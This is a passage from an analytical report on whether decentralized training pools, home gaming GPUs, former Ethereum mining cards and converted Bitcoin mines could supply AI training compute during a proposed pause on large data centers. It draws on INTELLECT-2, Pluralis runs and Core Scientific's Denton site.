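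Cards with 12 gigabytes or more are much more common, at around 30% of the computers in the survey. This suggests there are 40 to 60 million of them, but most are much slower. If each is equivalent to a twentieth of an H100, together they are equivalent to 2 to 3 million H100s. To use them, a pool would have to divide its model into smaller pieces, which would require more machines and more transfers over the internet.

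These figures assume that every card is running at its rated speed. At the efficiency of the contributors' machines in Pluralis-8B, the cards would do about half as much training as a data center with the same number of H100-equivalents.

In some Apple computers, the processor and graphics chip share one large memory. Long notes that the M3 Max supports 128 gigabytes, more than an H100, and draws about 100 watts. However, it reads that memory only about an eighth as fast as an H100 reads its own. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes using Macs to generate a model's attempts at tasks in reinforcement learning, while a data center chip updates the parameters.

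### What a household can spare

A good graphics card is of limited use to a pool if its home internet connection is too slow. Pluralis-8B required a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. *Agora* estimates that a machine might have to both send and receive 113 to 186 megabits per second at busy times, two to three times Epoch AI's figure for a typical home upload speed. In simulations with connections of 50 and 100 megabits per second, more averaging rounds were incomplete, but machines still exchanged nearly all the data. So a pool could probably admit homes with slower connections if it accepted slower training.

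A gaming computer with an RTX 4090 draws about 600 watts when the card is fully loaded. Running it for the 40 days of Pluralis-8B would use about 580 kWh, which costs nearly $100 at the average American household price of about 17 cents per kWh. In much of Europe it would cost considerably more. The owner might accept this for about a month, but over a two-year pause the electricity would cost about $1,800, more than the card's launch price.

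All of that electricity ends up as heat, as if a small electric heater were running day and night. This might be welcome in winter, but in summer the owner may also have to pay for air conditioning. An ordinary American household circuit can safely supply about 1,440 watts continuously, enough for two of these computers, so anyone running a dozen at home would need new wiring.

Owners also want to use their cards themselves. They could lend them while they sleep, but Pluralis-8B was badly suited to this. A new machine spent its first 400 steps receiving updated parameters without training, then another 100 warming up its optimizer on real text, still without contributing to the shared run. At about 49 seconds per step, this took nearly seven hours. Someone who lent a card for eight hours a night would have contributed little more than one hour of training, and if they took the card back to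 play a game, the machine would have had to start the process again when it rejoined.

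## INTELLECT-2: reinforcement learning on scattered machines

Reinforcement learning avoids the long warm-up that new machines needed in Pluralis-8B, because most machines only run the model and send back its attempts at problems. They store no gradients or optimizer state and don't exchange data with one another. A smaller group of machines, called the trainer, uses the attempts to update the model.

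Generating the attempts takes most of the time, often more than 90% according to Pluralis. A model generates one token at a time and must reread its parameters from memory for each one, so the chips spend much of their time waiting for memory.

In spring 2025 Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, tried this with strangers' machines. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes the two-week project. The company started from QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained to reason through problems and published for anyone to download.

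### One round of training

A round of INTELLECT-2's training went as follows:

1. The trainer published its current parameters, or weights, as a 62-gigabyte file. The generating machines, called workers, downloaded it from relay servers.
2. Each worker took a set of mathematics and programming problems and generated 16 answers to each.
3. The worker scored the answers, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It compared mathematical results with the known solution and ran programs against tests.
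4. Validators, computers that Prime Intellect trusted, checked the submissions.
5. Once the trainer had usable answers to 256 problems, or 4,096 answers in all, it updated the model eight times, using 512 answers each time.

The trainer compares each answer's score with the average for all 16 answers to the same problem. If 4 are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing, so the trainer discards such groups and waits for more.

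If the machines took turns, the trainer would sit idle while the workers generated answers, and the workers would sit idle during the update. In asynchronous training, the workers generate answers for a later step with whatever weights they have while the trainer processes answers that arrived earlier.

### How old the weights may be

In the main run, new weights took an average of 14 minutes to reach the workers, and collecting enough checked answers took another 29. Each training step took about 21 minutes, so by the time a batch was ready, the model had advanced about two steps, the delay the run was designed for.

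Old answers are less useful because they show how an earlier version of the model behaved. If the delay is too long, training can become unstable. Jaghouar and colleagues tested delays of up to four steps on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that it learned as well as with no delay. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AuroraRL*, argue that delays of several steps harm quality, and they allow only one step. Pluralis sets its limit at three versions of the weights. No experiment has established a general limit, and the safe delay probably depends on how much each step changes the model.

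A slow connection uses up this allowance quickly. Delivering 62 gigabytes in 14 minutes takes about 590 megabits per second. At 100 megabits per second, which Pluralis gives as roughly the global median, the download would take 83 minutes, and the weights would be about four steps old before the worker generated its first token.

Later systems send much less. Ruan and colleagues found that only 1 to 3% of the weights change in a typical step at the 16-bit precision that workers use. Reinforcement learning adjusts parameters by tiny amounts, and most adjustments disappear in rounding. For a parameter near 0.02, neighboring 16-bit values are about 0.00012 apart. If each step moves it by 0.000001, it needs about 120 steps to reach the next value, so fewer than one such parameter in a hundred changes at any step. The trainer can send only the changed values, and workers can still rebuild the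 new weights exactly.

This made each transfer 79 times smaller for a model with 8 billion parameters. The same reduction would cut INTELLECT-2's download to about a minute at 100 megabits per second. Ruan and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters on rented chips in up to four regions, and training ran within 9% of the speed of a single data center with fast links. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports transfers more than 100 times smaller in a working pool.

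### Who supplied the machines

Epoch AI says that more than 800 nodes generated answers for INTELLECT-2. Jaghouar and colleagues give neither a count nor a breakdown by hardware type. They thank 18 contributors, mostly by online handle, and two appear to be members of their team. If the list is complete, the average contributor supplied more than 40 machines, which suggests rented servers rather than home computers. The average download speed of 590 megabits per second also points to data centers, as does a remark that full servers of H100s returned answers sooner than other machines. If a pause had closed data centers, it would probably have removed much of this pool.

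Home hardware could take part in principle. Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT-2*, says a computer with four RTX 3090 gaming cards was enough. Few gaming computers have that many. The four cards have 96 gigabytes of memory in total, which is enough for the model's weights and some working space, while training the same model would take more than 500 gigabytes.

An owner with one card could shrink the model by storing each weight in 4 bits, which loses some quality. INTELLECT-2's validators would have rejected that model's answers, because their checks detect reduced precision.

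### How the validators checked answers

A dishonest worker could save money by running a smaller model, cutting its answers short or choosing easy problems. The main defense was TOPLOC, which has the worker record a compact fingerprint of the model's internal results every 32 tokens as it generates an answer. This slows generation by about 1%. A validator then feeds the finished answer through the correct model and compares the fingerprints.

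Checking is up to 100 times faster than generating because the validator already has the whole text and can process all of its tokens at once. Validators also check only a random sample of answers. Workers don't know which ones will be checked, so they have a reason to be honest about all of them.

Other checks dealt with particular kinds of cheating:

- An answer had to reach the maximum length or end where the model gave at least a 10% probability to stopping.
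- The probabilities of the chosen tokens had to look like the correct model's own choices. This catches a worker that generates text with a small model and uses the large one only to make the fingerprints.
- A formula based on the worker's address and the step number determined which problems it received, so it could not choose easy ones.

If an answer failed, the system removed the worker from the pool and penalized it. This check gives stronger evidence than Covenant AI's Gauntlet, which measures only whether an update helped on average. But workers scored their own answers, and the checks that Jaghouar and colleagues list confirm only that the reported scores are within a plausible range, so a worker could apparently have marked a wrong answer as correct.

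### Four times as much computing for answers as for updates

Generating answers used about 4.5 times as much compute as updating the model, so the pool did roughly four-fifths of the computing. Jaghouar and colleagues expect that share to grow as the problems get harder and more of the models' attempts fail.

The ratio is higher than operation counts would suggest. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six, so if the trainer used every answer, generation would need a third as much compute as training. A ratio of 4.5 would mean that the workers generated about 13 tokens for every one the trainer used. Discarded groups may account for some of this, but the figure may also count the capacity of the workers' chips rather than the operations they performed.

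The trainer was a single trusted cluster whose size Jaghouar and colleagues do not report. If answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the trainer would have used about 8 × 10^18 FLOP per step. Sixteen H100s at 40% of their rated speed could do that in 21 minutes, the time the trainer actually took. A trainer for a model of this size could therefore run on the 16 chips that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. On the same assumption about answer length, the trainer and workers together would have used roughly 4 × 10^22 FLOP in two weeks of continuous training, about two-thirds of INTELLECT-1's total.

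### What the run gained

Jaghouar and colleagues compared the finished model with the one they had started from:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

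Each AIME has 30 problems, so even the largest of these gains is less than one extra problem solved. The model improved more on the problems it was training on. It did not learn to keep its reasoning to a length the user requests, which was the run's other goal.

Jaghouar and colleagues blame the starting model, QwQ-32B, because Alibaba had already trained it extensively with reinforcement learning. It was also harder to train than a model with the same pretraining but no reinforcement learning. In their preliminary experiments, the model's output began to grow more random after about 150 steps, and training collapsed soon afterwards. They suspect that each round of reinforcement learning makes the next one less stable. If so, a pool could not improve the same published model indefinitely by repeating the process.

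The gain was much larger when Pluralis trained a model to answer biomedical questions by searching research papers, a task the model was bad at. Fourteen Macs in four countries generated answers for the open model, which has 8.3 billion parameters, and one B200 did the training. The model's success rate on questions it had not trained on rose from 29% to 63%. A Mac that joined partway through took 124 seconds to start generating answers with the current weights, and one contributor kept using his laptop while it ran. Pluralis reported these results itself and tested only one narrow task, but the run used real consumer hardware and a trainer well below MIRI's limit.

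### How much a pool could improve published models

A pause on large data centers would not remove the models that companies have already published. Pools could continue training these, starting from a far better model than they could pretrain themselves. INTELLECT-2 scored about the same on AIME 2024 as DeepSeek-R1, a leading open model released less than four months earlier, while Covenant-72B was about as good as a model from 2023. But nearly all of INTELLECT-2's ability came from Alibaba, which pretrained the underlying model on about 18 trillion tokens. That works out to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 80 times the estimate for the pool's run and well above the level MIRI's draft would prohibit.

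Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote when the run began that AI policy tends to assume only a few organizations can gather enough computing power to train powerful models. He thought runs like this could let loose federations do so too. INTELLECT-2's small gain only weakly supports this, but centralized projects give some idea of what more compute and a less heavily trained starting model could achieve.

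DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that reinforcement learning alone raised its pretrained model's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 71.0%. Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-3, started from the pretrained version of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports scores 1 to 8 points above those of Z.ai's own finished version on six tests, and the model was still improving when training stopped. However, Prime Intellect first trained it on more than 200 billion tokens of examples, many of them from a stronger DeepSeek model, so reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the difference.

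Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 in one place, on 512 H200s, data center chips about as fast as H100s. That is 32 times the limit in MIRI's draft. Of the 60 servers in the reinforcement learning stage, 44 generated answers, a task that a pool of scattered machines could do.

In December 2025, Epoch AI still ranked INTELLECT-2 as the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run. A much larger run in 2026 was geographically scattered but had a single owner. Cursor, which makes programming software, trained its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters. According to Ruan and colleagues, the run used GPUs in three regions because no single region had enough capacity. It also included further pretraining on code, so it was not purely reinforcement learning. A registry that covered data centers could include all of these sites.

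Reinforcement learning also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem a quarter of the time, a group of 16 answers will almost certainly include a correct one. If it solves the problem one time in a thousand, fewer than 2% of groups will, and the computation spent on the rest is wasted. In one of Prime Intellect's trials, a 7-billion-parameter model barely improved until the researchers removed the problems that were too easy or too hard for it.

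*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) found that during reinforcement learning, the model got better on average and also became more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts. The second result is some evidence against the view of some researchers that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach.

Memory may be a harder limit for home pools, because each worker has to run the whole model. Even at 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K2.5 takes up 520 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of about 22 RTX 4090s. Several homes could split the model, as Prime Intellect did with smaller machines in a later project to generate training data, but every token would have to pass through each home in turn. With one card per home and 50 milliseconds per transfer, a 10,000-token answer would take about three hours. At INTELLECT-2's pace,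 the trainer would have completed almost nine more steps in that time.

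## Ethereum's mining cards after the move to proof of stake

Until September 2022, the Ethereum blockchain paid the owners of millions of graphics cards to run them day and night. No volunteer project or AI training pool has attracted nearly as many cards. When the payments stopped, the owners had to find another use for their hardware. A training pool could in principle recruit any cards that remain, many of which would not appear in a registry of large clusters.

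### Why miners used graphics cards

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, so they need a way to decide who adds the next block of entries. Under proof of work, computers called miners compete by putting the block's contents and a guessed number through a hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable number. The first miner to get a result below a set target adds the block and receives new coins.

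Bitcoin's hash function consists almost entirely of arithmetic. Manufacturers designed ASICs, chips built for a single task, that do it far more efficiently than graphics cards. Ethereum's designers wanted people to be able to mine at home, so their function, Ethash, depends mainly on how fast a chip can read its memory. Each card stores a large table of data. According to Xilinx's *Ethash Kernel*, computing one hash takes 64 rounds of reading from this table. Each result determines where to read next, so the card cannot skip ahead. Each read fetches 128 bytes, which gives:

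data per hash = 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes

maximum hashes per second = memory bandwidth / 8,192

An RTX 3090 gaming card reads 936 gigabytes per second from its memory, so it should manage about 114 million hashes per second. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022) reports 120 million for a card tuned for mining.

Gaming cards already had fast memory, so chips designed specifically for mining Ethereum (ASICs) offered little advantage. Manufacturers eventually sold them, but the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which estimates cryptocurrencies' electricity use, found that only the last models were much more efficient than graphics cards.

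### The Merge

On September 15, 2022, Ethereum switched to proof of stake, an event known as the Merge. Under proof of stake, people deposit coins for the right to help add blocks and can lose the deposit if they cheat. The deposit was 32 ether, then worth about $50,000. Ethereum no longer needed the miners' computation and stopped paying for it.

Miners could switch to other coins, but these were worth much less. Mark D'Aria, who ran a company selling used graphics cards, told The Block that Ethereum provided 95% of the income from GPU mining. He said most small miners did not realize how much they depended on it.

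### How many cards the Merge freed

Nobody kept a list of miners, but researchers can calculate a network's total hash rate from how fast it finds blocks. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) puts Ethereum's at 874 trillion hashes per second a week before the switch. Dividing this by the speed of a typical card gives the number of cards.

The result depends on which cards miners owned and how much of the mining ASICs did. An old proposal to change Ethereum's algorithm, on the Ethereum Improvement Proposals site, says ASICs might account for as much as 40% of the network, while Kiffer and colleagues say ASICs were not prominent. The table therefore shows the results with no ASICs and with 40%. The H100-equivalents use rated speeds in dense 16-bit arithmetic: about 60 trillion FLOP/s for the RTX 3080, 41 trillion for the RTX 3070 and 6 trillion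 for AMD's 2017 RX 580.

| If every card were an | Hashes per second | Cards, no ASICs | Cards, 40% ASICs | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 | 95 million | 9.2 million | 5.5 million | 330,000 to 550,000 |
| RTX 3070 | 60 million | 14.6 million | 8.7 million | 360,000 to 600,000 |
| RX 580 | 30 million | 29 million | 17 million | 110,000 to 180,000 |

The real fleet was a mixture of card models. If RTX 3070s and RX 580s had each supplied half of the cards' hash rate, there would have been 13 to 22 million cards, worth about 230,000 to 390,000 H100-equivalents. Tom's Hardware's estimate of roughly 20 million cards falls within this range. The whole fleet's rated speed was about equal to that of one of the largest AI data centers of late 2025.

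Ethereum shows that paying people can attract far more hardware than relying on volunteers. Folding@home, a volunteer project, had about 280,000 graphics cards at its peak. Tom's Hardware estimated that an RTX 3080 earned about $2.30 a day before the Merge. At that rate, the Ethereum network was paying about $21 million a day, or nearly $8 billion a year. Ethereum could pay this by creating new coins that investors wanted to buy. A training pool would need a similar source of income to attract as many cards.

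### Where the cards went

Kiffer and colleagues looked for Ethereum's former mining power on other blockchains. They used the speeds of 12 popular cards to convert each network's hash rate into its Ethereum equivalent. At the peak, at least 41% of Ethereum's former hash rate had moved to other coins. Most of it went to Ethereum Classic, an older offshoot, whose hash rate rose from 50 to 308 trillion hashes per second.

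Most of these miners soon stopped mining. By March 2023, the additional computing power on the main alternative networks was about 12% of Ethereum's former total. The share of graphics cards still mining may have been lower, because Ethereum's ASICs could also mine Ethereum Classic.

After the Merge, mining was unprofitable for anyone paying ordinary electricity prices. Tom's Hardware found that an RTX 3090 earned about $2.80 a day before the Merge and $0.65 just after, while electricity for the whole computer cost $0.96 a day. Five months later, a given amount of mining still earned only about an eighth of what it had on Ethereum. According to Kiffer and colleagues, some of the remaining miners were betting that their coins would rise in value, and others wanted the heat or believed in the cause.

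The evidence on the rest of the cards is much weaker. Resale prices fell in the months before the Merge, which suggests that many miners were selling or that buyers expected them to. Gamers probably bought a large share, since the cards could still run games. Some owners rented out their cards through online marketplaces instead, and mining companies looked for customers in AI and graphics rendering. Nobody seems to have counted how many cards went to each use or were scrapped.

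The earlier estimate of home hardware already includes any former mining card now in a gaming computer, so adding the whole mining fleet to it would count those cards twice.

### Why a mining rig is bad at training

A typical mining rig consisted of six or more graphics cards on an open frame, attached to the cheapest computer that could run them. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance assumes that everything in a rig except the cards and power supply added only 3% to its electricity use. Such a basic computer was sensible for mining because each card could work independently and needed only occasional instructions. Training requires much more from the rest of the machine.

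Memory is the first difficulty. To mine Ethereum, a card had to hold a table in memory that grew steadily. According to figures from the mining service Kryptex, the table outgrew 5-gigabyte cards shortly before the Merge, so the cards still mining had at least 6 gigabytes, and many had 8. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, an 8-gigabyte card can train a model of at most 500 million parameters, and less in practice because intermediate results also take up memory. A replica of a 10-billion-parameter model would need at least 20 of these cards. Even Pluralis-8B required 24 gigabytes per card, which only the RTX 3090 had among the gaming cards miners commonly used.

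The cards in a rig also exchange data slowly. Miners usually connected each card through a cheap adapter that used one of the 16 data lanes a graphics card normally has. One lane carried about 1 gigabyte per second on the hardware of that time. In Pluralis's example, each layer passes 67 megabytes of results to the next. Sending them over one lane would take about 0.07 seconds, as long as an RTX 3090 needs to compute the layer. The cards could therefore spend half their time waiting, even before sending any data over the internet.

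An owner could move the cards to better computers, but the new processors, main memory and motherboards might cost more than the old cards are worth. Pluralis-8B required 80 gigabytes of main memory per machine, while many mining rigs had 4 or 8.

Internet connections could also be a problem. Miners chose locations for cheap electricity, and mining needs so little bandwidth that a slow rural line was good enough. HIVE, a large Canadian mining company, had sites near the Arctic Circle and in rural Quebec, although a company of that size can pay for a fast connection.

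Old mining cards are better suited to generating answers for reinforcement learning. The speed of this work, like that of Ethash mining, depends largely on memory bandwidth. A model with 7 billion parameters needs 3.5 gigabytes when each parameter is stored in 4 bits, so it fits on an 8-gigabyte card and loads through a single PCIe lane in a few seconds. But a model that small and compressed is far less capable than the 32-billion-parameter model in INTELLECT-2.

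### CoreWeave: from mining to a quarter of a million AI chips

CoreWeave is the best-known example of a mining company that moved into AI. Three commodities traders founded it in New Jersey in 2017, and it grew from a hobby into a business mining Ethereum on Nvidia cards, according to Fortune (2024). After cryptocurrency prices collapsed in 2018, the company, then called Atlantic Crypto, took its present name and began renting out its cards for other kinds of computing. It was already serving AI customers before the Merge, according to The Block.

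Some of CoreWeave's cloud business ran on old mining cards at first, but they cannot have contributed much to its later growth. The company's revenue was about $16 million in 2022, $229 million in 2023 and $1.9 billion in 2024. Even if the old cards had generated all of the 2022 revenue and the same amount each year after, they would have accounted for less than 1% of the 2024 total.

By the end of 2024, CoreWeave was running more than 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centers, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused cloud computing provider CoreWeave files for an estimated $3.5 billion IPO* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that it had raised $12.9 billion in debt secured on its assets. CoreWeave's *Prospectus* lists Nvidia's A100 and H100, both data center chips, as examples of GPUs. Mining gave CoreWeave experience in running large numbers of cards, but its AI business depends on chips it bought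 later and keeps in large facilities that a registry would cover.

### HIVE and Hut 8: old cards that earned little

HIVE tried harder to reuse its mining cards, switching them after the Merge to whichever smaller coin paid best. HIVE Blockchain Technologies' *Management’s Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (2023) says this initially used about 25 megawatts of its graphics card capacity. By mid-2023, its list of sites showed only 6.5 megawatts for graphics cards, all at Boden in northern Sweden.

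The filing also shows that HIVE's Nvidia cards brought in $60 to $80 per megawatt-hour of electricity in June 2023. The company's power in Sweden had cost the equivalent of about $29 to $48 per megawatt-hour, but a tax change that July was due to raise this to about $57 to $76. At those rates, mining on these cards would barely have covered the cost of electricity.

HIVE hoped AI would pay better. In July 2023, it had 38,000 Nvidia cards, and its chief executive told Blockworks that it was talking to companies and marketplaces about using the machines that had mined ether. The company wanted to earn $100 million a year from GPU computing, but was then earning at an annual rate of just over $1 million. Mining with 6.5 megawatts at the prices in the filing would have earned $3.4 to $4.6 million a year.

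HIVE's AI revenue grew after it bought new hardware. It announced a purchase of 96 GPUs and one of Nvidia's GH200 data center chips in December 2023, as CapEdge's list of its filings shows, and larger purchases followed. By August 2026, it had active and contracted rentals of about 7,800 GPUs worth about $110 million a year, according to Pulse 2.0's *HIVE Digital Technologies Reveals $110 Million Of Active And Contracted GPU Cloud*. That is about $14,000 per GPU a year, or $1.60 an hour, which is plausible for a modern data center chip but far too high for an old mining card. If the old cards still earned $1 million a year, they would account for less than 4% of HIVE's $7.1 million in revenue from AI and other high-performance computing in the latest quarter.

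Some of HIVE's older hardware is still useful for research. *Hive completes GPU research project in Paraguay* (Hive Digital Technologies, 2026) describes how researchers at Columbia University used the company's A40s, data center cards that Nvidia introduced in 2020, to pretrain models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The company says the A40s "matched" H100s, but only after the researchers adjusted for the chips' raw performance. An H100 is rated more than six times as fast. The company does not say whether these cards had ever mined Ethereum.

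Hut 8, another Canadian company, also planned to use its mining cards for AI. It had spent $30 million on CMP cards, which Nvidia made specifically for mining, according to ForkLog. These cards have no display outputs, so they are little use to gamers. Hut 8 opened its GPU rental business in 2024 with 1,000 H100s in a Chicago data center (Hut 8, 2024). Those H100s were still the only GPUs on the company's *Compute* page in 2025.

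### What is left in 2026

Most of the cards that mined Ethereum are now at least four years old, and some are nearly ten. Many ran continuously for years, which wears out the fans and dries out the material that carries heat away from the chips. A careful owner can replace both, but this is hardly worth doing for the cheapest cards.

Some of Ethereum's former mining cards are still mining. Kryptex's *EtcHash* (2026) describes Ethereum Classic as a coin for graphics cards and explains that its developers slowed the growth of the table that each card must hold in memory, so that even 4-gigabyte models could continue. The cards still mining are therefore likely to include many with so little memory that they are nearly useless for training.

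Older models are also losing software support. In August 2025, Nvidia dropped the GTX 10 series, which began in 2016, from version 13 of CUDA, its software for general computing on graphics cards. AMD had stopped supporting the RX 500 series in its equivalent software before the Merge. Owners can keep using old versions, but a pool would have to maintain separate software for those cards. The RTX 30 series, the most useful part of the fleet, still has support.

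There are no good figures on how many cards survive. If half of the fleet's computing power remains, it equals roughly 115,000 to 195,000 H100s, or about 1% of the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025. Running it would be expensive because, for the same rated speed, an RTX 3070 uses nearly eight times as much electricity as an H100, and an RX 580 uses about 40 times as much.

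## Bitcoin mining sites converted to AI hosting

Bitcoin mining machines cannot do AI work, unlike the graphics cards that once mined Ethereum, which can still do some. Bitcoin mining companies that switch to AI therefore convert only their sites. They keep the land, the grid connection and sometimes the buildings, and replace the mining machines with new AI chips, either their own or a tenant's.

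### Why a Bitcoin machine cannot train a model

In 2009, people mined Bitcoin on ordinary computers. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) describes how miners moved to graphics cards and then to reprogrammable chips, before ASICs replaced both from 2013 onward.

A Bitcoin ASIC's circuits are built to compute one hash function, SHA-256, which uses only additions, bit shifts and simple logic. Training a model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and the ASIC has no circuits for this, nowhere to store a model and no way to load a different program.

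A Bitcoin mining machine adds nothing to a pool's FLOP/s, because the hashes it computes are not operations on real numbers. Hash rates and FLOP/s are easy to confuse because the figures can be similar. The Antminer S21, a mining machine sold since 2024, computes about 200 trillion hashes per second, and an RTX 4090 gaming card performs about 165 trillion FLOP/s.

*Toward Thermodynamic Reservoir Computing* (2026) proposes reusing discarded mining chips for reservoir computing, in which a signal passes through a complicated but fixed physical system and software learns only to interpret the output. The paper suggests that a mining chip running outside its normal conditions might serve as this system. The idea is speculative, and the paper does not claim that the chips could do general-purpose computing.

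### What a miner has to rebuild

Bitcoin miners chose sites with large amounts of cheap electricity, which AI companies now need too. New grid connections are in short supply. The US Energy Information Administration noted in a 2024 article on mining that Texas's main grid operator had received requests to connect 41 gigawatts of new mining capacity and had approved planning studies for only 9 gigawatts. A company that takes over an existing mine can avoid some of the wait for a connection.

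The building usually needs much more work. A typical mine is a shed or a row of shipping containers in which fans blow outside air over the machines. Core Scientific's *Form 10-K*, the 2025 annual report of a large American mining company, reports that ordinary business servers use about 5 to 15 kilowatts per rack, a cabinet roughly the size of a wardrobe. AI racks increasingly need at least 50 kilowatts, and some need more than 100. Air often cannot carry away that much heat, so builders install pipes that bring liquid to the chips, along with pumps and outdoor equipment to cool the liquid again.

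Converted sites also need a more reliable power supply. A miner loses little when the power goes off, because each guess is independent of the last, and many miners in Texas agree to shut down when electricity is scarce. A training run that loses power has to restart from its last saved copy, and a tenant paying for expensive chips wants them running all the time. Converted sites therefore need backup batteries and generators.

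The site may also need a faster internet connection, because an AI tenant brings in large amounts of data and often serves customers from the same building. In February 2025, Core Scientific considered about 900 of its 1,300 megawatts suitable for AI, based on how close the sites were to large cities and fiber lines. A year later, it planned to convert all its capacity within three years.

Only then can the owner or tenant install the chips, which are the most expensive part. Published costs per megawatt differ greatly because they cover different parts of the work:

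| What the figure covers | Cost per megawatt |
|---|---|
| Building and main power supply for a 70-megawatt expansion at Denton, Texas | $1.5 million |
| Interior work on one existing building at Denton, for about 20 megawatts | $5.5 million |
| Core Scientific's construction costs for its newest leases | $11 million to $12 million |
| The whole Denton site, evidently including chips | about $38 million |

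The first figure comes from Core Scientific (2025), whose tenant was responsible for the rest of the expansion's cost. The third comes from MarketBeat's *What Core Scientific (CORZ) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. The second and fourth are calculated from Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026), which draws on building permits, satellite images and company statements. If construction at Denton cost about as much as it does for the newest leases, the chips and related equipment account for roughly 70% of the total.

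### Denton: from mine to 253,000 H100-equivalents

Core Scientific began converting its Bitcoin mine in Denton to AI hosting in November 2024. The tenant is CoreWeave, a former Ethereum miner. In this arrangement, known as colocation, Core Scientific provides the buildings, power and cooling, and CoreWeave owns the chips. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI is probably the user and that the chips are Nvidia B200s, but marks both as estimates.

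| Date | Power for computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 0 (construction begins) | 0 |
| May 2025 | 8 megawatts | 8,000 |
| December 2025 | 67 megawatts | 65,000 |
| March 2026 | 131 megawatts | 126,000 |
| July 2026 | 262 megawatts | 253,000 |
| May 2027 (planned) | 282 megawatts | 272,000 |

The first AI chips started running seven months after construction began, and all seven buildings were operating after 20 months. Work on an eighth was due to start in September 2026.

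Judged by rated speed, Denton alone now probably has more computing power than what remains of Ethereum's old mining fleet, and it has about 6,000 times as much as the pool that trained Pluralis-8B.

Core Scientific does not publish a contract value for the whole site. The last 70 megawatts added $1.2 billion in revenue over 12 years. At the same rate, the site's 260 megawatts would bring in about $4.5 billion.

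Buterin's proposed pause would last one to two years, about as long as it took to convert Denton. Someone who began converting a large mine on the first day of the pause would have little time left to use it, although the first few megawatts could be ready within months. They would also have to obtain the chips. Most of the risk therefore comes from sites where AI chips are already running, or are about to be, when the pause begins.

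### The contracts and why miners want them

Core Scientific's two main contracts are among the best documented:

| | CoreWeave | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | about 590 megawatts | about 530 megawatts |
| Length | 12 years | 15 years |
| Expected revenue | $10.2 billion | more than $14 billion |
| Revenue per megawatt per year | about $1.4 million | about $1.8 million |
| Progress by November 2026 | 485 megawatts delivered, the rest due by early 2027 | first delivery due in the first half of 2027, the last in 2028 |

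Core Scientific (2026) announced the AMD contract, which covers five sites, with its second-quarter results. AMD also has the right to reserve about 1.9 gigawatts more, but according to MarketBeat it has not yet committed to any of that capacity. The CoreWeave delivery figure comes from the third-quarter results, in which Core Scientific (2026) also reported $215 million in colocation revenue, up from $15 million a year earlier.

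A rough calculation shows why a miner would want such a tenant. An Antminer S21 uses about 3.5 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts can run about 28,600 of them, ignoring cooling. Together they compute 5.7 × 10^18 hashes per second. In late 2025 the whole Bitcoin network was computing about 10^21, so the site would win about 0.57% of the new coins. The network creates 3.125 bitcoins roughly every ten minutes, or 450 a day:

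450 × 0.57% ≈ 2.6 bitcoins a day

At bitcoin's March 2026 price of about $71,000, a miner earns around $670,000 per megawatt per year before paying for electricity or machines. Core Scientific expects more than twice as much from CoreWeave, and its tenants also pay for the electricity. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's own mining brought in $21.5 million and cost $33.7 million, while colocation made a gross profit of $80 million.

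Core Scientific is leaving mining altogether. CryptoPotato's *Core Scientific to Exit Bitcoin Mining by 2027* (2026) reports that the company planned to stop by December 2026 and already had nearly 50% fewer machines running at the end of September than at the end of 2025.

Other miners are also moving toward AI, at different speeds. According to Bloomberg's *Bitfarms to Wind Down Bitcoin Mining to Focus on AI Data Centers* (2025), Canada's Bitfarms planned to stop mining over two years, starting by converting a Washington state site that made up less than 1% of its developable capacity. Ansari (2026) names IREN and Riot among the publicly traded miners taking on AI work while Bitcoin's price was under pressure. MARA, another large miner, is adding AI but continuing to mine.

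### How many AI chips the mines could power

The best public count of American cryptocurrency mines is from January 2024. EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* identified 137 sites using company reports, trade publications, news articles and miners' replies to letters from members of Congress. It found the maximum power use of 101 of these sites, which totaled 10,275 megawatts, about 2.3% of average American electricity demand.

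Not all of this power could go to AI chips. Core Scientific had about 1,400 megawatts of utility power at the end of 2025, which it expected to provide 920 megawatts to customers. Cooling and other equipment use some of the difference. If the other mines have the same ratio, and tenants get as much computing out of each megawatt as at Denton, the result is:

10,275 × (920 / 1,400) ≈ 6,750 megawatts for computing

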